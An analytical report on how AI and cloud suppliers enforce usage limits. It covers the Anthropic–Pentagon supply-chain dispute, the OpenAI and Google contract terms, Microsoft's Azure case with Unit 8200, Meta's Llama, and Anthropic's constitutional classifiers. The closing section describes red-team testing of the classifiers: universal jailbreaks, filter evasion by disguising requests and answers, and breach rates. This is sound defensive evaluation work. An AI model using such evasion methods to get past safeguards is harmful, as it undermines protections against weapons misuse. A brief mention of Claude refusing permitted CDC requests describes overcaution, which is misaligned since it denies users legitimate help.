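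Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the department could not do without it.

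The Pentagon then sent new wording, which Anthropic said "made virtually no progress" on either prohibition, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei publicly refused the demand on 26 February. The same day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two prohibitions would have barely restricted the Pentagon, but Anthropic was mainly worried about surveillance that is legal.

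At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the formal designation letter later that day.

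### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They have similar definitions, but Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
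| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Interim order | 26 March: blocks the designation and both February orders | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, the government's case rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, after Hegseth had already ordered the designation. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access that would let it do so, which the government did not rebut. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Judge Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to deploy it, and that many other software suppliers could attempt the same thing.

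She also found that section 3252 concerns covert acts, so a company that openly insists on contract terms does not meet the definition. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had not seriously considered less drastic measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

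Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael wrote in the memo that the risk had grown partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government responded that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly.

That answer is partly convincing, because on 24 February Hegseth made the threat conditional on the contract terms and did not ask Amodei to stop talking to reporters. The government may have wanted Anthropic to sign more than it wanted the company to stay quiet, which would also explain why Michael was still negotiating after the designation. But that motive would not justify the designation under section 3252, because wanting leverage in a negotiation is not a reason to think that a supplier will commit sabotage.

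The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Judge Gregory Katsas thought it made little difference whether the risk came from the current model or the next one, because the Pentagon would need a new model within months (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

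Katsas, who wrote the September ruling, read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it, neither of which requires a bad motive. The issue for him was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that this reading turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way to pressure suppliers. Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

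The disagreement is between wording and purpose, as it is with Fuller's memorial truck. The majority's reading is easier to defend under section 4713 than it would be under section 3252, because "any person" includes a loyal American company. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts, and courts commonly read such a phrase in light of the words before it. Henderson's reading fits the list better. It also avoids the strange result of treating a supplier as a security risk for stating its terms openly, which is the opposite of what a saboteur would do.

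The two rulings concern separate designations, so they do not formally contradict each other. The California judgment removes the government-wide ban and the ban on dealing with military contractors. The D.C. ruling still lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from procurements covered by section 4713. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). As of 5 December there is no public sign of a decision.

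Neither court decided whether Anthropic's two prohibitions were reasonable or whether the company could have enforced them. Even under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can still buy AI from other companies.

### Surveillance that the law allows

Parnell's remark that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal is only partly true. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone location history from the phone company. Government agencies have taken the view that this ruling does not apply to location data they buy from brokers, which is collected by ordinary phone apps. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it held this view and that its staff had searched purchased location data from phones in the United States five times in two and a half years.

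Labour may have been the main constraint on using commercial data for mass surveillance. Suppose an intelligence office buys a year of location records for every phone in a city of a million people. The records carry advertising identifiers instead of names, but a phone that stays at one address overnight and at one office on weekdays is easy to link to a person using property and employment records, which are also for sale. If an analyst needed ten minutes for each phone, the whole city would take about 83 years of full-time work. AI agents could do it in days, and could also identify which residents visit a mosque, an abortion clinic or a union hall.

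As the agencies read the law, no step of the project needs a warrant. The Pentagon's intelligence rules do require an authorised purpose and limit how staff handle data about Americans, but the executive branch wrote those rules and can change them. An "any lawful use" clause would therefore permit the project if the office had an authorised purpose, while Anthropic's prohibition would have ruled it out.

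Amodei gave this as the main reason for keeping the prohibition. He pointed out that agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. In an internal memo that The Information published in March, he wrote that the Pentagon had offered near the end to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing "bulk acquired data". If his account is right, the two sides disagreed about a specific practice that is currently legal, and Michael's description, "very close", may have been accurate.

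Anthropic's term, "mass surveillance of Americans," does not clearly settle some cases. Investigators might search a million phones for the few that were near a bombing, which involves everyone's data but produces a short list of suspects. The Pentagon also continuously checks the records of people who hold security clearances, who are numerous and mostly American but agreed to the checks. The term may not protect foreigners who live in the United States. The Pentagon had a legitimate complaint that officials could not always tell what the term would forbid.

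In his emails, Amodei also defended the surveillance limit on the technical ground that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. This is a weaker argument because better engineering could fix that problem, while the objection to what a government could do with a working system would remain.

### What counts as a fully autonomous weapon

The weapons prohibition matched neither the Pentagon's definitions nor the law. Amodei's February statement described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people "out of the loop entirely" and automate both the selection of targets and the attack. The DoD Directive defines autonomous weapons more broadly, to include weapons that a supervisor can stop. The contract's term, "lethal autonomous warfare", may be narrower in another respect, since a gun that only shoots down uncrewed drones may not count as lethal.

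| What Claude would do | Under the Directive | Under Anthropic's prohibition | Under "any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest targets to an officer, who approves each one | Not an autonomous weapon | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fire a ship's gun at incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Disputed: nobody approves each shot, but a person is supervising | Allowed |
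| Choose and attack enemy boats without approval | Autonomous, so it needs two senior approvals | Banned | Allowed once approved |
| Plan routes for that patrol boat while other software picks the targets | Part of an autonomous weapon | Disputed: Claude does not select or attack anything | Allowed once approved |

The conflict is clearest in the third row. The Directive lets officials approve the weapons in that row, so the Pentagon can follow its own policy without promising what Anthropic asked for. The first row shows how much Anthropic was willing to allow. Its prohibition did not cover recommending targets, even at the pace reported from Iran, where an officer's approval may be little more than a formality.

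Amodei based this prohibition on reliability and did not claim that such weapons are always wrong. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. A prohibition based on reliability should expire when the technology improves, but the contract would have needed to specify who would decide that it had improved and what tests they would use.

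### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's order. It published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. A few days later, after heavy criticism, it announced stronger wording on surveillance. Google has not published its contract, so the terms are known only from passages that The Information reported in April 2026.

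| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "all lawful purposes" | "any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans at home, including with purchased personal data | The system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Weapons | The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | The system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control |
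| Later changes to the law | OpenAI says today's standards continue to apply | No term reported |
| Technical safeguards | OpenAI runs its own, and supplies the models only through the cloud | Google must help adjust safety settings and filters when the government asks |
| Supplier's staff | OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances | No term reported |
| Supplier's veto | OpenAI says it could end the contract after a breach | The contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions |

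OpenAI's weapons clause adds little to the Pentagon's own rules. It applies only where some law or policy "requires human control", and the Directive does not require a person to approve each attack. If the Pentagon approved the patrol boat under the Directive, OpenAI could not easily use this clause to refuse. The company argues that supplying models only through the cloud prevents their use in autonomous weapons, which often have to work without a connection. Dependence on the cloud is an obstacle for a drone under radio jamming, but a model in a data centre could still send commands to a boat with a satellite link.

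The published text only partly supports OpenAI's claim that later legal changes will not loosen its terms. It cites the 2023 edition of the Directive, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date, which could mean whatever policy is in force at the time. The surveillance clause cites statutes by the year Congress passed them, as lawyers normally do even when they mean the amended version. A contract meant to preserve today's rules should do so explicitly, and perhaps attach copies.

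The revised surveillance clause is much stronger. It expressly covers "commercially acquired" personal information, so OpenAI would have good grounds to refuse the project that tracks a whole city. The Pentagon could reply that the clause begins by referring to applicable laws, which permit the purchase. It could also argue that it was looking for foreign agents and collected data on Americans only incidentally, which is plausible because the clause includes the word "intentionally". OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services without a further change to the contract, which excluded some of the most likely users, at least for a time.

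Google could object to the same project, but the wording in its contract is much weaker. "Should not" is less binding than "shall not", and "appropriate human oversight" would allow even mass surveillance if an official supervised it. Google has no veto under the contract and must help adjust its filters, so the prohibition is mainly a statement of what the parties intended.

OpenAI's own safeguards and staff gave it some chance of noticing a breach, which was an advantage over Anthropic. If a classifier flagged thousands of requests to identify Americans by their phone records, staff with security clearances could ask why. Anthropic had firmer prohibitions but could see almost nothing of what the Pentagon was doing, and to enforce a ban a supplier needs both firm prohibitions and a view of how its product is used.

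### What NSPM-11 leaves of the contract

The White House responded to the dispute in NSPM-11. Sections 2(c) and 3(b) are meant to prevent suppliers from disabling or altering an AI system without government approval, and they direct agencies to end contracts with companies that show a contrary "pattern of conduct".

The first rule makes military sense because a commander cannot rely on a system that a company might switch off during a battle. It would also protect the military from a supplier that had been hacked or bought by a rival. But the rule addresses a power that Anthropic did not have. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company could not access its models once they were on Pentagon systems.

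The rule has more effect on suppliers that run their models in the cloud and update their safeguards themselves. If OpenAI discovered a new misuse of its model and wanted to add a classifier to stop it, the change would probably count as altering the system, so the government would have to approve a safeguard against its own conduct. A refusal trained into the model before delivery seems safer, because the Pentagon can test for it and decide whether to accept the model. But it is less precise. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control, and Anthropic had to arrange a fix.

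The agency that wants the system decides what meets the "pattern of conduct" standard. Shutting down a model mid-operation would obviously qualify. It is less clear whether questioning two or three uses would, or repeatedly refusing to sign a contract without restrictions. In his memo, Michael counted it against Anthropic that an executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation, although Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection. If asking questions can end a contract, suppliers will ask fewer, and they have few other ways to detect a breach.

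A supplier can still negotiate limits before it signs, decline to renew, or sue, but suing is of limited use. Standard federal contracts require the supplier to keep performing while a dispute is pending. A court would usually award money for the supplier's losses, and a supplier loses almost nothing when its customer spies on someone else. The people in the phone records are not parties to the contract and would struggle to enforce it.

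A supplier's threat to leave still has some value when its product is hard to replace. Weeks after the designation, agencies were reportedly preparing to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites reports that the NSA had begun deploying it. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the threat riskier, because the Pentagon can treat a supplier's restrictions as grounds for excluding it from both its own defence contracts and those of other companies.

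### Who should set the limits

The best argument for the Pentagon is that control of the military should rest with democratic authority. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. Whoever interprets "mass surveillance" or "fully autonomous" in a doubtful case has power over military operations, and most doubtful cases arise under pressure. Michael said in court papers that Anthropic had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception, which an officer facing incoming missiles should not have to do.

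The problem also grows with the number of suppliers. If one company prohibited autonomous weapons, another offensive hacking and a third any help with nuclear planning, commanders would have to keep track of which model they could use for each task. A company could also use the same power for purposes that Anthropic's supporters would hate, such as refusing to help defend an ally because the company's owner sympathised with the attacker.

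Anthropic's side can accept that the government decides military policy and still claim a right not to take part. A government that needs a product normally has to find somebody willing to sell it. The maker may also know better than the buyer where the product fails, and it can set limits for that reason without taking over military decisions, as an aircraft manufacturer does when it publishes a maximum speed. The executive branch is also only one part of an elected government, and "lawful" often means what its own lawyers conclude in secret, under rules it can rewrite, about surveillance that no court will hear of.

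The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to choose a different supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. It does not justify telling thousands of private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic, and the government did not try to defend that instruction in court. Anthropic's argument is strongest before a contract is signed. Once the military depends on a model, the supplier should not be able to improvise restrictions, so the limits and any exceptions must be precise enough for the military to apply without calling the supplier. On the evidence in Lin's ruling, Anthropic never interfered with an operation, but the two short phrases stating its limits were not precise enough.

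One company's refusal also does little to protect people whom the Pentagon could track with a competitor's model. Congress could protect them by requiring a warrant for purchased data. The "any lawful use" terms that the Pentagon insists on would then exclude tracking them without a warrant, whichever company supplied the model.

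## Breaches discovered from outside: Microsoft's cloud and Meta's open models

Anthropic would probably have learned of any Pentagon breach of its terms only from a leak or a contractor. Microsoft and Meta found out from journalists that foreign militaries had apparently broken their terms. Microsoft owned the servers involved and could switch some services off, but Meta had already released its model for anyone to download.

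### Intercepted calls on Azure

In a joint investigation published on 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the NSA, had stored recordings of Palestinians' mobile phone calls on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, since 2022. According to Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025), the unit's own servers could not hold the calls of the roughly 5.3 million people in the West Bank and Gaza, and its staff spoke of "a million calls an hour".

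By that July, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands and Ireland held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of the data may have belonged to other units. Sources said that officers used the calls to identify bombing targets in Gaza, and to blackmail people or find grounds to detain them.

Microsoft replied that it had not known about the surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. According to Ynetnews' *IDF uses Microsoft cloud to monitor Palestinians, report says*, the Israeli military responded that its agreements with technology companies are subject to judicial review and that it acts within international law. The military thus defended the programme's legality without denying that the recordings exist.

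Microsoft announced on 15 August that its standard terms of service prohibited this type of use. However, its Acceptable Use Policy, which covers all its online services, doesn't mention mass surveillance. It forbids using the services illegally or "to violate the rights of others". A separate code of conduct for Microsoft's AI services, in its April 2025 version, forbids unlawful surveillance and any "persistent tracking" of a person without valid consent. The code would cover using Microsoft's AI to translate the calls, but storing them would be a breach only if it violated the Acceptable Use Policy.

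If Israel is right that the interception was lawful, the case against storage depends on the phrase about other people's rights, which doesn't specify whose law defines those rights. Recording a whole population's calls is a very clear violation of privacy, so Microsoft's reading is reasonable. But a customer could fairly complain that the company enforced a principle it had stated elsewhere instead of a term in the contract. Microsoft could remove that complaint by adding "mass surveillance of civilians" to the uses its policy prohibits.

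### Why the first review found nothing

Microsoft had already investigated once, after the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Azure and AI translation had risen sharply following the Hamas attack of October 2023. The company interviewed dozens of employees, read internal documents and hired an outside firm. In its May statement, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It cautioned that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. These limits do not explain why the review missed the recordings, which were reportedly stored in Microsoft's own data centres.

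The law firm Covington led the second review, with help from technical consultants. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators never opened the ministry's files. They examined Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, emails and internal messages, and found evidence for "elements" of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Dutch storage and AI services. Such records can show how much storage a customer bought and which services it ran, but probably not whether a particular file is an intercepted call. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

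Both reviews relied on Microsoft's own documents but came to different conclusions, most likely because the second team knew which unit and which storage to look for. The Guardian's allegations were also narrower than the question of whether Microsoft's products had harmed anyone.

Another possible reason is that some employees knew more than they told headquarters. Leaked documents described daily contact between Microsoft and the unit, and Microsoft staff had instructions not to name it. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites reports in Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's activities. The subsidiary's chief and several managers have since left.

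Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, does not mention these departures, but in it the company promises to review how it manages security clearances in some countries. An engineer with an Israeli clearance may be legally barred from telling a manager in the United States what a customer is storing, so a company can be unable to act on a breach that its own employees know about.

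### What Microsoft switched off

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued, as did many other agreements, including licences for Office and Windows. *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (Associated Press, 2025) noted that the military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the unit from moving its surveillance to one of them.

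An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the decision did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. This claim is plausible, although officials would probably play down any loss. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that, according to military officials, the unit had expected the move and backed up its data. Sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. The unit had seven weeks to do so between the first article and the cut-off.

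Acting faster would have been risky. If a newspaper wrongly accused a hospital of misusing patient records, an immediate suspension could endanger patients. Microsoft's terms therefore promise reasonable notice, unless the company believes it must act at once, and limit any suspension to what is reasonably necessary. As a compromise, Microsoft could freeze the suspect data during the investigation so that the customer couldn't add to it or export it, but an intelligence agency might still need some of that data to prevent an attack.

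Berger thinks technology companies may have to act as a check on state surveillance, because courts tend to defer to governments on national security and agencies under pressure are poor at restraining themselves. But he asks where a company should stop. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself, and not just to hosting it, it might have to withdraw Word and Excel from Unit 8200 too. A workable test is whether the surveillance programme depends on the service. The unit could write its reports in another word processor, but it had turned to Azure because it had nowhere else to put the recordings.

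In December 2026 the campaign groups Eko and The Rights Forum accused Microsoft of hosting parts of Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care or family visits. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that the groups relied on internal Microsoft records from a whistleblower, which Amnesty International's Security Lab had reviewed. The groups asked for an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, which, unlike a journalist, can compel Microsoft to answer questions.

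### An adapted Llama model

Meta's case began on 1 November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military dialogue and question answering. The researchers had described the tool in an academic paper. Daily Maverick (2024), which carried the report, says two of them belonged to research bodies under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research institution. Reuters did not establish that any military unit was using ChatBIT.

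Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* bans uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and the Llama 4 policy kept those words. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced the exception to this ban for American defence agencies and contractors, which reportedly also covered agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (BOOM's *Meta Grants US Government Access to Llama AI, Contradicting Policy*).

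Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The company added that one "outdated" version of Llama was "irrelevant" when China was already investing more than a trillion dollars in AI, according to the Ghanaian Times' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. In its statement in Gizmodo's *Open Source Bites Back*, Meta also argued that Chinese companies were releasing their own open models as fast as American companies were.

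The argument about alternatives is sound, and a Chinese army laboratory needs Llama even less now than it did in 2024. But that argument supports publishing models and doesn't justify the ban. If it doesn't matter whether a rival army uses Llama, the ban mostly restricts licensees who would have obeyed it anyway.

Under the licence, Meta can terminate the agreement for a breach, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. If the user refuses, Meta can sue in California. If Meta sued a Chinese military institute, it would have to persuade the court that it had jurisdiction, prove how the institute was using a model on its own computers, and enforce the judgment in China, where courts rarely enforce American ones. Damages would be hard to calculate because Llama is free to download. Even if Meta won, it could not check whether the institute had kept a copy.

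The same remedies could work well against an arms company in Brazil with an office in Miami. An American court could reach its assets, its customers would ask about a lawsuit, and its lawyers would probably advise against using Llama in the first place.

Running a model only on the developer's servers does not fully solve the problem either. According to OECD's *China Uses US AI Models to Enhance Military Capabilities* (2026), Reuters reported in July that Chinese military researchers had trained local systems on the outputs of American models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A company that notices an account collecting answers in bulk can close it, but it cannot recall the answers or control the system trained on them, just as Meta cannot control a downloaded copy of Llama.

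### What a supplier can see and stop

The table compares five ways of supplying AI. A hosted interface lets another company's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

| Arrangement | What the supplier can observe | What it can stop | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own chat product | Conversations, and patterns across an account | Single answers, or the whole account | What the user does with an answer, and the purpose of an innocent-looking request |
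| Its hosted interface | Requests and answers, unless the customer has negotiated less monitoring | Single answers, or the customer's access, which also cuts off that customer's innocent users | Who the end user is, and what the surrounding software does |
| A customer's cloud account | Bills, storage volumes, services used and messages with its own staff; it may also monitor AI services automatically | Particular subscriptions | The content of stored files, if it has promised not to look |
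| A classified network | Often nothing after delivery, unless it has cleared staff on site | Uses the model learned to refuse before delivery; US agencies' suppliers may not disable a system without government approval | Nearly all individual uses |
| Downloaded weights | Only what users publish or somebody leaks | Nothing on existing copies; it can stop publishing new models | Nearly everything |

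Meta is technically unable to monitor a model once someone has downloaded it, while Microsoft could not look at stored files because it had promised its customers privacy. Microsoft could change that promise, but the hospitals, banks and newspapers that use the same cloud have good reasons to want it kept.

Automatic monitoring of AI services would not necessarily have detected the Israeli programme. Microsoft reserves the right to run classifiers on those services, but there is no obvious way to tell from a translated phone call whether the speakers agreed to be recorded. The number of calls would be better evidence, and Microsoft could count them without listening to any.

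### Proposals and their privacy costs

**Customer checks** happen before a sale. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026) reports that Microsoft is strengthening its reviews of national security contracts before it signs them. It also plans periodic reviews in response to new information, such as a change in a project's scope or the outbreak of a war. These later reviews seem more useful here, because Microsoft always knew who Unit 8200 was but says it did not know what the unit was storing.

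These checks barely reduce an intelligence agency's privacy, though they do reveal its plans to a supplier. Checks on every customer would be much more intrusive. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, and to report those training powerful models that could help with cyberattacks. Under this rule, a dissident group that rents a server would have to trust the company to protect its members' names from hackers and governments.

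**Audit rights** would let the supplier or an independent inspector examine how a customer uses the service. Microsoft's new measures do not include them. An inspector could have found out what was in the Azure archive by listening to a sample, but another stranger would then have heard Palestinians' private calls. A less intrusive inspection would cover file types, access logs and retention settings, and the inspector would tell the supplier only whether the customer had broken the terms. A dishonest customer could mislabel its files, though hiding the purpose of millions of recordings would take some effort.

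The bigger obstacle is that an intelligence agency can switch suppliers. According to The Decoder, Israeli defence units have already moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, which are building data centres in Israel to keep government data out of foreign regulators' reach. The digital rights group EFF says Amazon did not acknowledge its request for transparency. Audit rights would therefore need to be in every large supplier's contracts, which would probably require a law.

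**Duties to report** could apply to employees or to the company. Microsoft has opened an anonymous channel for staff to raise concerns about how customers use its technology. But if only four engineers worked on a secret project, their manager can easily guess who wrote the report. More than a dozen Microsoft employees lost their jobs or were arrested after protests over Gaza, which may discourage colleagues from using the channel, even though reporting differs from protesting.

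A law could also require the supplier to notify a regulator when it finds evidence of a prohibited use. Regulators would then hold files on customers who had done nothing wrong, and a supplier might avoid investigating so that it had nothing to report. Also requiring regular reviews would reduce that temptation but expose more customers to scrutiny.

None of these measures would do much to prevent prohibited uses of downloaded weights. Meta could demand identification before each download, but anyone who passed the check could share the file. A developer that wants to be able to cut off a foreign army has to keep its model on its own servers, which means every user must send their requests to a company that can read them.

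## Classifiers that block help with biological weapons

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can run a classifier on every request. Anthropic enforces its ban on help with biological weapons this way, and its researchers have described the method in two papers.

Most people would understand the rule "Do not help anyone make a biological weapon", but it gives a software filter very little guidance. It doesn't specify whether a student may ask how a virus enters a cell, or whether a vaccine maker may ask how to grow one. The company has to decide such cases before the filter can run.

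### From a sentence to a filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that sorts topics into harmful and harmless. Their version for chemical weapons classes acquiring, purifying and scaling up restricted chemicals as harmful, and high-school chemistry, common medications and the properties of household chemicals as harmless. Without the list of harmless topics, the classifier refuses far too many innocent questions.

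A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes questions and answers in every category. Other software translates, rewords and disguises these examples so that the classifier learns to recognise the same request in many forms. The researchers also add ordinary harmless requests from contractors, not customers.

Developers train a language model on the labelled examples until it can score how likely a text is to be harmful. The 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier updates its score with each new word or part of a word, so it can stop an answer partway through.

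Somebody must also choose the threshold score at which the classifier blocks a request. If it is 0.9, a request that scores 0.8 goes through. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also wrongly flags more permitted requests, which are called false positives. Sharma and colleagues first decided how many false positives they would tolerate on sets of ordinary conversations, then picked the thresholds that stopped the most attacks within those limits. The right limit depends on how many harmless questions the company is willing to refuse to stop one dangerous answer, so no experiment can determine it.

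When a score exceeds the threshold, the system can refuse the request, send it to a weaker model, or pass it to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer.

### What the tests found

Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards, and a universal one works on nearly every question in a field. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers at many stages, so a jailbreak that works only once is much less dangerous.

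To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a method that could extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six questions.

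A simplified version of a calculation in the paper shows why a 60% chance of a good answer at each step may not be enough for an attacker. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting good answers at all ten is 0.6%. Real attackers can try again and fill some gaps from textbooks, so the protection is weaker than this calculation implies.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, which was too much for a commercial product. The researchers therefore built a more selective version, aimed only at chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This version faced only automated attacks, since the 3,000 hours of human attacks had been on the prototype. The 0.38% figure is imprecise because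 it represents about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak. Attackers also got past the filters by disguising requests or answers so that neither looked harmful by itself. These disguises make the model less capable by varying amounts. On a hard science exam, Claude's score fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with another.

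Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. Because this took more computing power, they put a check that uses little computing power in front of it. In the final design, that check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers Claude already computes while it writes. The probe sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to the classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

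In the table, a serious breach is an attack that extracted answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Serious breaches found | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, with the older design as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
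| A small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| A probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is the fall in compute overhead, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% for the final system, low enough to run it on all traffic. The evidence that this system is also the most robust is weaker. Testers found one breach in 198,000 attempts, and would have found about two at the breach rate of the design in the row above. The new architecture also doesn't explain most of the fall in refusals since 2025, because the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% after it was retrained and recalibrated.

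Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. But expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the previous design, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A state weapons programme could presumably put in the same effort.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag permitted requests if very few requests break the rule on biological weapons. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests, of which 100 break the rule. If the classifier flags 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, it will flag 95 requests that break the rule and about 5,000 that don't.

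| Stage | Requests that break the rule | Harmless requests | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | about 5,000 | under 2% |
| Still flagged after a second check that keeps 95% of true flags and 1% of false ones | about 90 | about 50 | about 64% |
| The same, if the second check keeps 20% of false flags | about 90 | about 1,000 | about 8% |

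The cause is the low base rate, the share of all requests that break the rule. The figure of 100 is invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real one. If 10,000 requests broke the rule, about 65% of the same classifier's flags would be right without any second check.

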